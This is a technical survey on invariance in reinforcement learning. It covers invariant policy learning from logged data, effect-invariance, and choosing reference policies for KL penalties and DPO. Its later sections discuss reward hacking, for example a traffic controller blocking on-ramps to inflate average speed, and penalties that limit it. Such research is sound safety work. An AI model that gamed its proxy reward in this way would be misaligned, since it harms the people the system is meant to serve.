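Some projects train the representation separately. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) combines robot demonstrations with videos of motionless scenes from several viewpoints, and trains the network to produce similar features for the same scene under different cameras, lighting and clutter. These videos are easier to collect than demonstrations because no one has to operate the robot. Other methods use a frozen image network already trained on a large collection of pictures. According to *VIGOR* (2026), if the agent plans with a learned model of its environment, both the image features and the model's predictions must stay consistent when the images change.

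*DeGuV* notes that augmentation enlarges the range of inputs the agent has to learn from, so training takes more experience. Altering images also cannot imitate physical changes, such as a stiffer hinge. Researchers imitate those by varying the physical settings of a simulator, a technique called domain randomisation. Raileanu and colleagues count this as a form of augmentation, but it is available only where a simulator exists. Sonar and colleagues suggest using it to generate training environments for IPO, for example with keys of many colours. More colours would help IPO, but they would also help ordinary training, since each new colour makes it harder for any policy to succeed with a separate routine for every key.

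## Invariant outcomes and invariant effects of actions

Invariant Policy Optimisation has no guarantee for new environments. Researchers have proved such guarantees for a simpler kind of problem, in which each decision is independent of the others.

### Contextual bandits and logged data

In a contextual bandit, each round consists of one observation (the context), one action and one reward, and the action has no effect on later rounds. A doctor who chooses between two drugs for each new patient faces roughly this problem. A policy's return is the reward from that round, and the agent never learns what reward a different action would have produced.

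In medicine, the agent usually cannot experiment. It has to learn from logged data, meaning the contexts, actions and rewards from an earlier policy $\pi_0$. If doctors gave the second drug mainly to the sickest patients, its average result may look poor even if it is the better drug. The standard correction weights each reward $r$ by how much more often the new policy $\pi$ would choose the logged action:

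$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\, r\right]$$

If only 10% of a group of patients received the second drug, each patient who received it counts ten times when we estimate what would happen if the whole group received it. This correction works only if the earlier policy gave every action some chance in every context and chose actions using only information in the logs.

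### Invariant sets of variables

*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) extends the contextual bandit to several environments. The distributions of the context and hidden variables can change between environments, but the reward always depends on these variables and the action in the same way. If no relevant variable is hidden, the environments differ only by covariate shift. Invariance is then unnecessary, because with enough data, ordinary training on the pooled logs finds a policy that is optimal in the worst case.

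Hidden variables change this. In a version of their main example, $U$ is a hidden genetic factor, $M$ is a blood marker related to it, and $C$ is the patient's condition:

$$U := \varepsilon_U, \qquad M := \gamma_e U + \varepsilon_M, \qquad C := \alpha_e + \varepsilon_C$$

The first drug has an expected reward of $C + U$ and the second of $-(C+U)$. All noise terms are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The environment sets the average condition $\alpha_e$ and the link $\gamma_e$ between the marker and the hidden factor.

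Suppose $\gamma_e = 1$ and $\alpha_e = 0$ in training. The best estimate of $U$ is then $M/2$, so the best policy chooses the first drug when $C + M/2$ is positive. A more cautious policy ignores the marker and chooses the first drug when $C$ is positive. The table gives the average reward of each policy and the highest average reward that any policy could earn using $M$ and $C$.

| Environment | Policy using $M$ and $C$ | Policy using only $C$ | Best possible |
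|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| $M$ equally variable but unrelated to $U$, $\alpha_e = 0$ | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $\gamma_e = -1$, $\alpha_e = 0$ | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| $\gamma_e = -10$, $\alpha_e = 5$ | 2.97 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| $\gamma_e = -100$, $\alpha_e = 50$ | 33.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The policy that ignores the marker is built on an invariant set of variables. A set $S$ is invariant if, under any policy that uses only the variables $X_S$, the reward has the same distribution given $X_S$ in every environment. In particular,

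$$\mathbb{E}^{e,\pi}[r \mid X_S = x] = \mathbb{E}^{e',\pi}[r \mid X_S = x] \quad \text{for all } e, e' \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$$

Here the only invariant set is $\{C\}$. Any set that contains $M$ fails because the marker's link to $U$ changes, and the empty set fails because the average condition changes.

Saengkyongam and colleagues tested this in a simulation with the same structure but three drugs and randomly chosen coefficients. They gave the learning algorithm the invariant set and trained both kinds of policy on 10,000 logged rounds from two or six environments. They then measured each policy's regret, the gap between the best attainable return and the policy's own, in many new environments. The invariant policy's worst regret stayed bounded however far the new environment was from the training ones, while the other policy's did not.

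The two-drug example shows why. The policy based on $C$ loses only what knowing $U$ could have added, which averages at most 0.80. The other policy multiplies the marker by a fixed weight, so when $\gamma_e$ is large, the marker can outweigh even a very clear condition. Each resulting mistake adds more regret as $\alpha_e$ grows. In the last row of the table, this policy's regret is about 16.

### The worst-case guarantee

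Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest total reward in the training environments among all policies that use only an invariant set. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that, in every environment, $\pi^*$ earns at least as much reward as giving everyone the same drug, even if we choose that drug with hindsight. Under stronger assumptions, they also prove that no policy of any kind has a higher minimum return across $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$.

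Both results assume that an invariant set exists and that every combination of context values can occur in every environment, so the policy never has to extrapolate to new ones. The second also requires the following:

- **Direct influence:** every hidden variable affects the reward directly. Without this, there may be several invariant sets, and the one that does best in training need not be best in the worst case.
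- **Adverse environments:** for every environment, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains another with the same distribution of contexts, but in which the unstable variables carry no information about the hidden ones. The second row of the table is such a counterpart to the training environment.

Ignoring the marker is worthwhile because of the adverse environments. If $\gamma_e$ were between 0.9 and 1 in every environment, the marker would always improve decisions, and a policy that ignored it would lose reward without any benefit.

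To find the invariant sets from data, one must also assume that any set found invariant in the training environments is invariant in the others. This assumption requires training environments that differ enough. The method in *Doubly robust identification of treatment effects from multiple environments* (2025) needs similar variety to estimate the average effect of a treatment. According to the paper, two environments can be enough, but if each intervention affects only one variable, the number needed grows in proportion to the number of observed variables.

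### Testing for invariance with logged data

Testing whether the reward given $X_S$ has the same distribution in the logs from each environment can wrongly reject an invariant set $S$, because the logged actions may depend on variables outside $S$.

Suppose that, in the two-drug example, the earlier policy gave the first drug to 90% of patients with a positive marker and 10% of the others. Among patients with $C = 0$, the average reward in the logs is 0.45 if $\gamma_e = 1$ and −0.45 if $\gamma_e = -1$. The averages differ only because the marker guided the choice of drug, and this difference makes $\{C\}$ look as if it is not invariant. If doctors had tossed a coin instead, the average would have been 0 in both environments.

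Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore resample the logs to imitate a policy that does depend only on $X_S$:

1. Choose a test policy $\pi_S$ that uses only $X_S$, such as the coin toss. Under their assumptions, any such policy gives the same verdict if there is enough data.
2. In each environment, draw a smaller sample from the logs, favouring rounds with a high ratio $\pi_S(a \mid x)/\pi_0(a \mid x)$. For the coin toss, this ratio is 0.56 for patients who received the drug that their marker made likely and 5 for the others.
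3. Compare the errors in predicting the reward from $X_S$ across environments, as in invariant causal prediction.

The algorithm repeats this test for every set of variables, trains a policy on each set that passes, and returns the policy with the highest estimated reward. If no set passes, it returns nothing. With many variables there are again too many sets to test, so the paper suggests screening or a greedy search.

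Resampling also discards most of the data. The proof that the test rarely rejects an invariant set requires the resampled data set to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of logged rounds. In simulations with 1,000 to 81,000 rounds, the test usually accepted the invariant set at every sample size, and accepted the other sets less often as the data grew. For the same number of rounds, it rejected those other sets more often when the data came from more environments.

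They also applied the method to records of about 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies widely between people. The policy recommended a low, medium or high dose. The environments were four clusters of research groups with similar racial mixes, which roughly correspond to continents. On the original data, the invariant policy did about as well as policies that ignored the environments. The researchers then hid two genetic factors and added an artificial variable whose relation to those factors differed between clusters. With these changes, the invariant policy did better than the others in most test clusters. In one test cluster, the invariance test had failed to exclude the artificial variable.

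### When only the effect is stable

An invariant set is often too much to ask for. Imagine an app that can send its users a suggestion to go for a walk. Let $a = 1$ if it sends one and $a = 0$ if it does not, and let the reward be the number of minutes the user then walks:

$$r = b_e + a\,h(x) + \varepsilon$$

The baseline $b_e$ is 10 minutes in a car-dependent suburb and 30 minutes in a city centre. A suggestion's effect $h(x)$ is +5 minutes if the user is free and −2 minutes if the user is busy and finds it annoying.

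| Context | Suburb, no suggestion | Suburb, suggestion | City, no suggestion | City, suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 10 | 15 | 30 | 35 |
| Busy | 10 | 8 | 30 | 28 |

Given the same context and action, people in the city walk 20 minutes more. The environment affects the reward directly, so no invariant set exists and the earlier algorithm would return nothing. But the best action is the same in both places, because it depends only on the sign of $h(x)$.

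Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, replace invariance of the reward with a weaker condition. Let $\tau^S_e(x,a)$ be the difference in expected reward, given $X_S = x$, between always choosing $a$ and always choosing a fixed baseline action. The set $S$ is effect-invariant if this difference is the same in every environment. Equivalently, the expected reward of action $a$ splits into two parts,

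$$\psi(x,a) + \nu(x,e)$$

where the first does not depend on the environment and the second does not depend on the action. The second part can depend on the context, so the baseline may also be higher for free users than for busy ones.

This condition is stronger than requiring the best action to be the same everywhere, which is close to what Invariant Policy Optimisation requires. Saengkyongam and colleagues note that agreement on the best action is not enough for their guarantees. In the previous section's example of the robot with two doors, following the lamp is the best choice in both training environments, but its advantage over choosing the other door is 0.6 in one and 0.8 in the other, so the lamp is not effect-invariant. The sensor is effect-invariant because the advantage of following it is always 0.5.

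Estimating effects still requires distinguishing the environments. Suppose the app sent suggestions in 10% of cases in the suburb and 90% in the city, and both places supply equal amounts of data. Among busy users in the pooled logs, those who received a suggestion walked 26 minutes on average and the rest walked 12. Suggestions seem to add 14 minutes, but they actually reduce walking by 2. Weighting each record by the inverse of the probability of its logged action in its own environment corrects this, giving averages of 18 minutes with a suggestion and 20 without.

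This correction also requires that the app relied only on information in the logs. *Outstrumental Variable Regression* (2026) assumes a similar stability to estimate effects when ordinary regression would be misleading. In its model, the action can be a number or a list of numbers. The action's average effect is linear and the same in every environment, but each environment has its own intercept.

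### Testing for effect-invariance

Saengkyongam and colleagues propose two tests of whether $S$ is effect-invariant. The simpler one fits a regression with three parts: a baseline for each environment, an effect of the action that all environments share, and an adjustment to that effect for each environment. If $S$ is effect-invariant, all the adjustments are zero, so a standard Wald test checks whether their estimates are compatible with zero. A weighting scheme keeps the test valid even if the baseline is not linear, but the effect itself must be linear.

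The second test drops this requirement. It uses part of the data to fit a model $\hat\mu_e(x,a)$ of the expected reward, then gives each remaining round a score that estimates the effect of the action:

$$\hat\mu_e(x,1) - \hat\mu_e(x,0) + \frac{a\,\big(r - \hat\mu_e(x,1)\big)}{\pi_0(1 \mid x)} - \frac{(1-a)\big(r - \hat\mu_e(x,0)\big)}{\pi_0(0 \mid x)}$$

The average score given $X_S$ equals the true effect if either the reward model or the action probabilities are correct. Suppose the reward model wrongly predicts that busy users in the suburb walk 10 minutes with or without a suggestion. The 10% who receive a suggestion walk 8 minutes on average, so their average score is $(8-10)/0.1 = -20$. The others have an average score of 0. The average over the whole group is −2, which is the true effect. The test checks whether the average score given $X_S$ depends on the environment.

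In simulations with 1,000 to 8,000 rounds, both tests wrongly rejected the effect-invariant set about 5% of the time, as intended, except that the Wald test rejected it too often when the effect was not linear. When its assumptions held, the Wald test was better at rejecting the other sets.

### Using the effect in a new environment

The zero-shot result resembles the earlier guarantee. Saengkyongam and colleagues assume that the agent has contexts from the new environment but no rewards, which is slightly more information than the strict zero-shot setting allows. For each effect-invariant set, they train a policy that chooses the action with the largest effect, then use the new contexts to estimate which set's policy would bring the largest average gain. If an effect-invariant set exists and effects that are stable in training remain stable in the new environment, the resulting policy does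 at least as well there as the best fixed action.

The policy is also optimal in the worst case among environments with the same distribution of contexts, provided that in at least one of them the remaining variables do not help choose an action. The worst case is measured by the gain over the baseline action rather than by total reward, because with total reward the environment with the lowest baseline could determine the result even if the policy worked well there.

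The few-shot version also uses a small number of rewards from the new environment. Let $x_N$ be the variables outside $S$. In a linear model, the effect in the new environment is

$$\tau_{\text{new}}(x,a) = \tau^S(x_S,a) + \theta_a^\top\big(x_N - \mathbb{E}[x_N \mid x_S]\big)$$

where the first term comes from the training environments. The second averages zero for any given $x_S$, so it can refine the known effect without contradicting it. Only $\theta_a$ has to be learned from the new rewards, which should take less data than learning the whole effect from scratch. Saengkyongam and colleagues offer this as an extension and do not test it in an experiment.

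They do test the zero-shot method, on data from HeartSteps V1, a 42-day trial of an app much like the one in the example. The app randomized whether to send a walking suggestion, up to five times a day. Each of 27 users counts as an environment, with about 160 decisions on average, and the reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the next half hour. Four variables could influence the effect of a suggestion: the time of day, the user's location, how much the user's activity at that time had varied over the past week, and how often the user opened the app.

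No set of these variables passed the test for full invariance at the 5% level, but five sets passed the test for effect-invariance. The set containing only time of day had the highest p-value, 0.61. Every set that included app use had a p-value close to zero, so the effect of a suggestion, conditional on app use, apparently differs between people. A pass is weaker evidence than a rejection, and two of the five sets had p-values below 0.1, so more data might have ruled them out.

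The researchers then held out one user at a time, trained policies on the others, and compared the policies on the held-out user. The trial was over, so they simulated each user's responses with a regression fitted to that person's own data. The effect-invariant policy beat a policy based on all four variables for 17 of the 27 users. The average improvement was small but statistically significant (p = 0.008). Doing better for 17 of 27 users could easily be due to chance, so the significance must come mostly from the gains being larger than the losses.

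### When the effect is not stable

Effect-invariance fails if a hidden variable changes the effect and its distribution differs between environments. Suppose a suggestion adds 6 minutes in dry weather and subtracts 4 in rain, and the app does not record the weather. The average effect is +4 where it rains 20% of the time and −2 where it rains 80% of the time, so the best action also differs. Recording the weather would restore the invariance.

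The condition can also fail when the best action stays the same. If a suggestion makes people walk 50% longer, it adds 5 minutes to a baseline of 10 minutes and 15 minutes to a baseline of 30. The effect is then invariant on a logarithmic scale, which the HeartSteps analysis uses, but not in minutes. However, a policy that maximises the average logarithm of minutes may not maximise the average number of minutes.

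In longer sequences of decisions, the baseline may no longer cancel out. Suppose an action adds 5 to the current reward but ends the episode one round early, which forfeits that round's baseline reward. The total effect is +2 where the baseline is 3 and −5 where it is 10. The action's effect on the whole return, including its influence on later situations, therefore has to be invariant, not just its effect on the immediate reward.

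Logged data also become less informative. If the earlier policy chose the new policy's preferred action half the time, only about one in 1,000 logged sequences of ten decisions matches the new policy throughout. The HeartSteps analysis avoids these difficulties by treating a user's decisions as separate rounds, although one suggestion may well affect the response to the next. Both papers leave dependence over time to future work. Saengkyongam and colleagues add that the role of invariance in full reinforcement learning is not yet well understood, despite the work of Sonar, Zhang and their colleagues.

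## Choosing a reference policy by invariance

The guarantees for invariant and effect-invariant policies compare a policy with a fixed action. In practice, researchers more often compare a policy with another policy. A reference policy is a fixed policy that researchers use either to constrain a second policy during training or as a baseline for comparison. If the reference relies on a nuisance factor, a policy trained to stay near it will tend to rely on that factor too. The definition of an invariant policy suggests a way to choose a better reference.

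### Anchors, baselines and experts

The most familiar reference policy is a frozen copy of the language model being trained. When developers fine-tune a model by reinforcement learning, they often add a KL penalty, a loss term that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the copy's. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), this copy is typically saved after supervised fine-tuning on example answers and before any reinforcement learning. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) argues that the field has overlooked the question of which model should be the reference, because developers almost always use the initial fine-tuned one.

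A reference policy can also be a baseline. Someone replacing a working insulin controller wants assurance that the new one is no worse, so the old controller's return is the minimum acceptable return, whether or not the old controller is used in training.

Finally, a reference can be an expert to imitate, such as the clinicians in Bica and colleagues' intensive-care records or another trained policy. In *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019), a simulated robot learned to reach a target much faster with a KL penalty towards a policy that had already mastered the task. The drawback is that somebody must already have a solution.

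The requirements for a reference policy depend on how it is used. An anchor has to give some probability to every action that may turn out to be right. A baseline can be mediocre, though a guarantee of outperforming it is then weaker. An expert has to be right, because a policy that imitates it will repeat its mistakes.

### What a KL penalty preserves

For an observation $x$, let $r(x,a)$ be the reward for action $a$. Training with a KL penalty maximises

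$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,r(x,a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}$$

where $\beta > 0$ sets the price of moving away from the reference. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the best policy step by step. The probabilities must sum to 1, so we add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a \mid x)$ to zero:

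$$r(x,a) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(a \mid x)$ gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\exp(r(x,a)/\beta)$ times a factor that is the same for every action. The factor has to make the probabilities sum to 1, so

$$\pi^*(a \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,a)/\beta)}{\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a' \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,a')/\beta)}$$

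In tasks with many steps, the solution has the same form, but the action's long-run value replaces the reward (*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, 2026).

Under the formula, training with two actions multiplies the reference's odds by a number that depends only on the rewards and $\beta$. In the example of the robot with two doors, a lamp and a sensor, suppose the lamp now marks the wrong door while the sensor points to the correct one. If the correct door earns a reward of 1, the other earns 0, and $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of the correct door by $\exp(1/0.5) \approx 7.39$.

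One reference policy follows the lamp and gives the correct door, the one the sensor indicates, a probability of only 0.10. Training raises that probability to about 0.45 (odds from 1/9 to 0.82). Another reference ignores the lamp and gives the same door a probability of 0.75, which training raises to about 0.96 (odds from 3 to 22). The reward is accurate and training reaches its optimum in both cases, but the policy anchored to the lamp-following reference still opens the wrong door more than half the time.

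| $\beta$ | Reference follows the lamp (0.10) | Reference chooses at random (0.50) | Reference ignores the lamp (0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Lowering $\beta$ to about 0.19 would also bring the first reference up to 0.96. But developers use the penalty largely because their reward is an imperfect measure of what they want, and with a weaker penalty the policy can exploit the reward's errors more.

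The formula also shows how a nuisance factor can affect the trained policy through the reference. If the lamp moves to the other door and the rewards stay the same, the log-odds of the trained policy change by exactly as much as those of the reference, whatever the value of $\beta$. A large difference in reward can make this shift unimportant, but when two actions earn the same reward, the trained policy chooses between them exactly as the reference did. But if both the reference and the reward depend on the observation only through a representation $\Phi$, so does the trained policy.

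*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a policy with a finite KL penalty must give zero probability to any answer that has zero probability under the reference. If the reference always follows the lamp's signal, the trained policy therefore cannot choose the correct door when the lamp signals a different one, however large the reward.

### The selection criterion

No published method appears to select or learn the reference policy for a KL penalty by testing it for invariance, so the criterion here applies Sonar and colleagues' definition of an invariant policy. The candidates might be saved versions of one policy, policies trained with different image alterations, or hand-written controllers. Each consists of a representation $\Phi_k$ and an action rule $\pi_k$. The criterion keeps the candidates for which $\pi_k$ is optimal in every training environment given $\Phi_k$, and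 among these prefers the one with the highest total return.

To apply it, we need each candidate's regret relative to its own features:

$$\Delta_k^e = \max_{\bar\pi} J^e(\bar\pi \circ \Phi_k) - J^e(\pi_k \circ \Phi_k)$$

A candidate qualifies if $\Delta_k^e = 0$ in every training environment. The procedure is then as follows.

1. List the suspected nuisance factors and build environments in which each one varies, if possible until its link with the best action reverses.
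2. Run every candidate in every environment and estimate its return.
3. Freeze the candidate's representation and train a fresh action rule on it in each environment separately. The improvement over the original rule estimates the regret.
4. Reject any candidate that improves by more than sampling error in any environment.
5. Among the rest, choose the candidate with the highest total return. If several tie or none is left, the choice needs a further rule.
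6. Test the chosen candidate in environments that played no part in the earlier steps.

For the last step, one can measure regret at increasing distances from the training environments, as Saengkyongam and colleagues did in their simulations.

In the two-door example, the correct door is on the left half the time, the sensor is right 75% of the time, and the lamp is right 80%, 90% and 10% of the time in the three training environments.

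| Candidate | Returns | Regrets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees both signals, follows the lamp | 0.80, 0.90, 0.10 | 0, 0, 0.80 | Rejected |
| Sees both signals, follows the sensor | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 | Rejected |
| Sees only the sensor and follows it | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0, 0, 0 | Chosen |
| Sees neither, chooses at random | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0, 0 | Passes, but has a lower return |

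Without the third environment, the criterion would choose the lamp follower, as Invariant Policy Optimisation would. A weaker variation in that environment may not change the choice. If the lamp were right 60% of the time there, a candidate that sees only the lamp would still do best by following it, and its total return would be 2.30, compared with 2.25 for the sensor. This candidate fails only if the lamp there is wrong more often than right.

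The rejection step can also rule out a policy that a comparison of total returns would favor. Suppose there are five environments of the 80% kind, five of the 90% kind and one of the 10% kind. Following the lamp has the higher total return, 8.60 against 8.25, but the single 10% environment is enough to reject it.

A more awkward problem is that the test accepts only one of the two sensor-following candidates, although they behave identically. For a neural network, the result depends on which layer we treat as the end of the representation. Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks often retain both useful and spurious features, so if we choose the last hidden layer, the test could reject every candidate. We could instead treat the recommended action as the only feature. The fresh rule could then only follow the recommendation or replace it, for instance by always taking the opposite door.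 This weaker test still rejects the lamp follower but accepts both sensor followers.

Using the reference as an anchor also creates a tension, because the rule that maximises return is usually deterministic, and a deterministic reference leaves training nothing to correct. A reference that gives the sensor's door 75% has a regret of 0.125 in all three environments only because it sometimes goes against the sensor. It makes sense to test the candidate's most probable action and then use its full probabilities as the anchor.

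The test tends to be too lenient in practice. If the fresh action rule trains badly, it yields no improvement, and the candidate looks better than it is. Small regrets are also hard to detect, because with a success rate near 75% and 1,000 attempts, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points.

### Default policies that see less

The nearest established technique is to hide information from the reference policy. Galashov and colleagues train a "default policy" alongside the agent, with a KL penalty between the two, but give the default policy only part of the agent's input. For a walking robot, it might receive the joint angles but not the target's location. It cannot copy the agent, so it learns the agent's average behaviour over all the situations that give it the same input, which in this case is mostly walking. The divergence between the two policies was low while the robot walked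 and rose sharply near a target, where the robot had to stop and turn.

This made learning considerably faster for simulated robots with complex bodies when rewards were rare. With frequent rewards or simple bodies, it helped little or not at all. In a set of 30 first-person tasks with 648 possible actions, even a default policy that received no observations was better than a uniform one. It had learned to move forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%. A uniform reference ignores every nuisance factor, but it is a poor anchor here. Under the KL formula, if one action out of 648 earns a reward of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, training raises its probability only from 0.15% to 1.1%.

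Hiding a nuisance factor from the default policy guarantees that the policy ignores it, so a researcher who knows about the lamp can hide it. But the method doesn't check whether the remaining behaviour is optimal in each environment. A default policy that sees the lamp but not the sensor will learn to follow the lamp if the agent does. Galashov and colleagues also mainly measured how fast agents learned, rather than how well they perform when a correlation is reversed.

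Hiding too much information from the reference policy also hurts transfer. When Galashov and colleagues reused a default policy on a harder box-moving task, it helped more if its inputs also included the position of the box. *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (2019) reports that transfer to a new combination of tasks succeeded only when the low-level controller received the box position and training used a KL penalty.

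Salter, Hartikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn what to hide. They prove two results that pull in opposite directions. Adding inputs to the reference can only increase the shift in its input distribution between old and new tasks:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(b)\,\|\,q(b)\big) \ge D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(c)\,\|\,q(c)\big) \quad \text{if } c \text{ is a subset of } b$$

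But adding inputs also lets the reference match the agent's behaviour more closely. The APES method gives the reference the whole history and learns a weight for each part, with a penalty that favours concentrating the weight on a few parts. It beat earlier hand-chosen restrictions in a maze and in a block-stacking task. Many of the weights end up at zero, but the method does not force them to, so the theorems apply only loosely.

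A small shift in the inputs does not guarantee invariance. The lamp marks the left door half the time in every environment, so its distribution never shifts, even when its relation to the correct door reverses. The shift criterion therefore accepts a reference policy whose only input is the lamp, but the regret test rejects it as long as one of the training environments contains the reversal.

### A guarantee relative to the reference

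Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the reference policy as both an anchor and a baseline. They consider an agent that optimises a proxy reward $\tilde R$ because nobody can write down the true reward $R$. For example, a traffic controller might maximise average speed as a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated when people drive normally, but the controller can also raise average speed by blocking the on-ramps so that highway traffic flows freely.

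Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy $\rho$-correlated (they write $r$ for $\rho$) if its correlation with the true reward is $\rho > 0$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy.

Let $\mu_\pi$ be the distribution of states and actions under policy $\pi$, and let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference. With returns scaled to an average reward per step, the theorem states that

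$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})}\right)$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how far the new policy's situations and actions differ from the reference's, and it is especially large when the new policy favours ones that are rare under the reference. Suppose $\rho = 0.8$ and the proxy return rises by one standard deviation. With a divergence of 1, the true return must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. With a divergence of 4, the true return may fall, by at most 0.25 standard deviations.

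The usual KL penalty compares action probabilities in each state, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of that kind can support such a bound in general. Slightly smaller insulin doses, for example, look harmless one at a time but can add up to dangerous glucose levels. The table gives median true returns over five runs, where higher is better.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
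|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent did far worse than the reference policy on every task. The $\chi^2$ penalty did better than the KL penalty throughout, and on glucose control it recovered most of the possible gain. The penalty strength for each method was chosen to maximize the true reward, which would be unavailable in a real application. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing actions and comparing situations are equivalent, and $\chi^2$ was only slightly better than KL.

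A guarantee of doing no worse than the reference policy is almost useless if the reference follows a misleading lamp. The correlation between proxy and true reward can also change with the environment. Suppose the proxy rewards the robot for opening the lamp's door and the reference chooses at random. The correlation is then 0.6 where the lamp is right 80% of the time, 0.8 where it is right 90% of the time, and −0.8 where it is right 10% of the time, which violates the theorem's assumption. Choosing the reference by invariance addresses the first problem, but the proxy still needs to be checked separately in every environment.

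### Should the result depend on the reference?

Li, Lan and Qi (2025) argue in *InSPO* that if the aim is to satisfy human preferences, the best policy should not change with the reference policy. They raise this objection to direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods. DPO trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

Li and colleagues analyse a common objective in which a policy's answer competes with a rival answer drawn from the reference. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80% of the time. If the reference mostly produces B, the best reply is A, and if it mostly produces C, the best reply is B, so the optimal policy depends on the reference. A policy that could see the rival answer would always pick the one people usually prefer to it, whatever the reference produces. Li and colleagues prove that the optimum doesn't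 depend on the reference for an ideal policy that sees the rival.

The method used in training is less independent of the reference policy. Its loss still divides the policy's probabilities by those of the reference, and its solution is again the reference tilted by a reward. The deployed model also isn't given a rival answer. The method did improve on DPO on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, raising the win rate from 16.3% to 23.9% for one model and from 32.6% to 35.3% for another. But within each model family, every method started from the same checkpoint, so these results don't show that different references would lead to the same policy.

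The objection would be decisive if the reward were accurate everywhere, because developers could lower $\beta$ towards zero and the reference would stop mattering. As long as the reward is incomplete, something else has to determine behaviour in the cases it gets wrong or does not cover. Making the policy independent of the reference would not remove spurious preferences either. If annotators favour long answers, a policy that satisfies them perfectly will favour long answers too, whichever reference it started from.

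Removing spurious preferences during training can leave the reference's own ones in place. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, add pairs of equally good answers that differ only in a spurious feature such as length. DPO scores an answer by $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so two answers $y_A$ and $y_B$ tie when

$$\frac{\pi(y_A \mid x)}{\pi(y_B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_B \mid x)}$$

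If the reference policy prefers the longer of two equally good answers by three to one, a policy trained perfectly on this tie keeps that ratio. Moya and colleagues' theoretical measure of spurious reliance is likewise zero when the policy has the same spurious weights as the reference. Their method can prevent training from adding bias, but an unbiased result also requires an unbiased reference.

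*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys methods that use no reference policy and methods that use several. Averaging several references dilutes a flaw in one of them but doesn't remove it. If we average the log-odds of the two references in the door example, the correct door has a probability of 0.37 before training and 0.81 afterwards, compared with 0.45 after training with the flawed reference alone and 0.96 with the other.

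### Updating the reference during training

A fixed reference also limits how far a policy can improve. One remedy is to replace it with the latest policy after each round of training. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) points out that this changes the target. With a fixed reference, training looks for the best policy near the starting point, while repeated updates let the policy move away and pursue the reward alone. If each round reaches its optimum, $n$ rounds give

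$$\pi_n(a \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\,\exp\big(n\,r(x,a)/\beta\big)$$

which is the same as dividing $\beta$ by $n$. In the door example, the lamp-following reference goes from 0.10 to 0.45, 0.86 and 0.98 in three rounds. An accurate reward therefore wears the flaw away.

Updating the reference can work better than gradually weakening the penalty, even though the two have the same optimum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a declining $\beta$ worked better than a constant one but not as well as resetting the reference. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the policy close to a region where the reward model was accurate, which a declining $\beta$ does not ensure.

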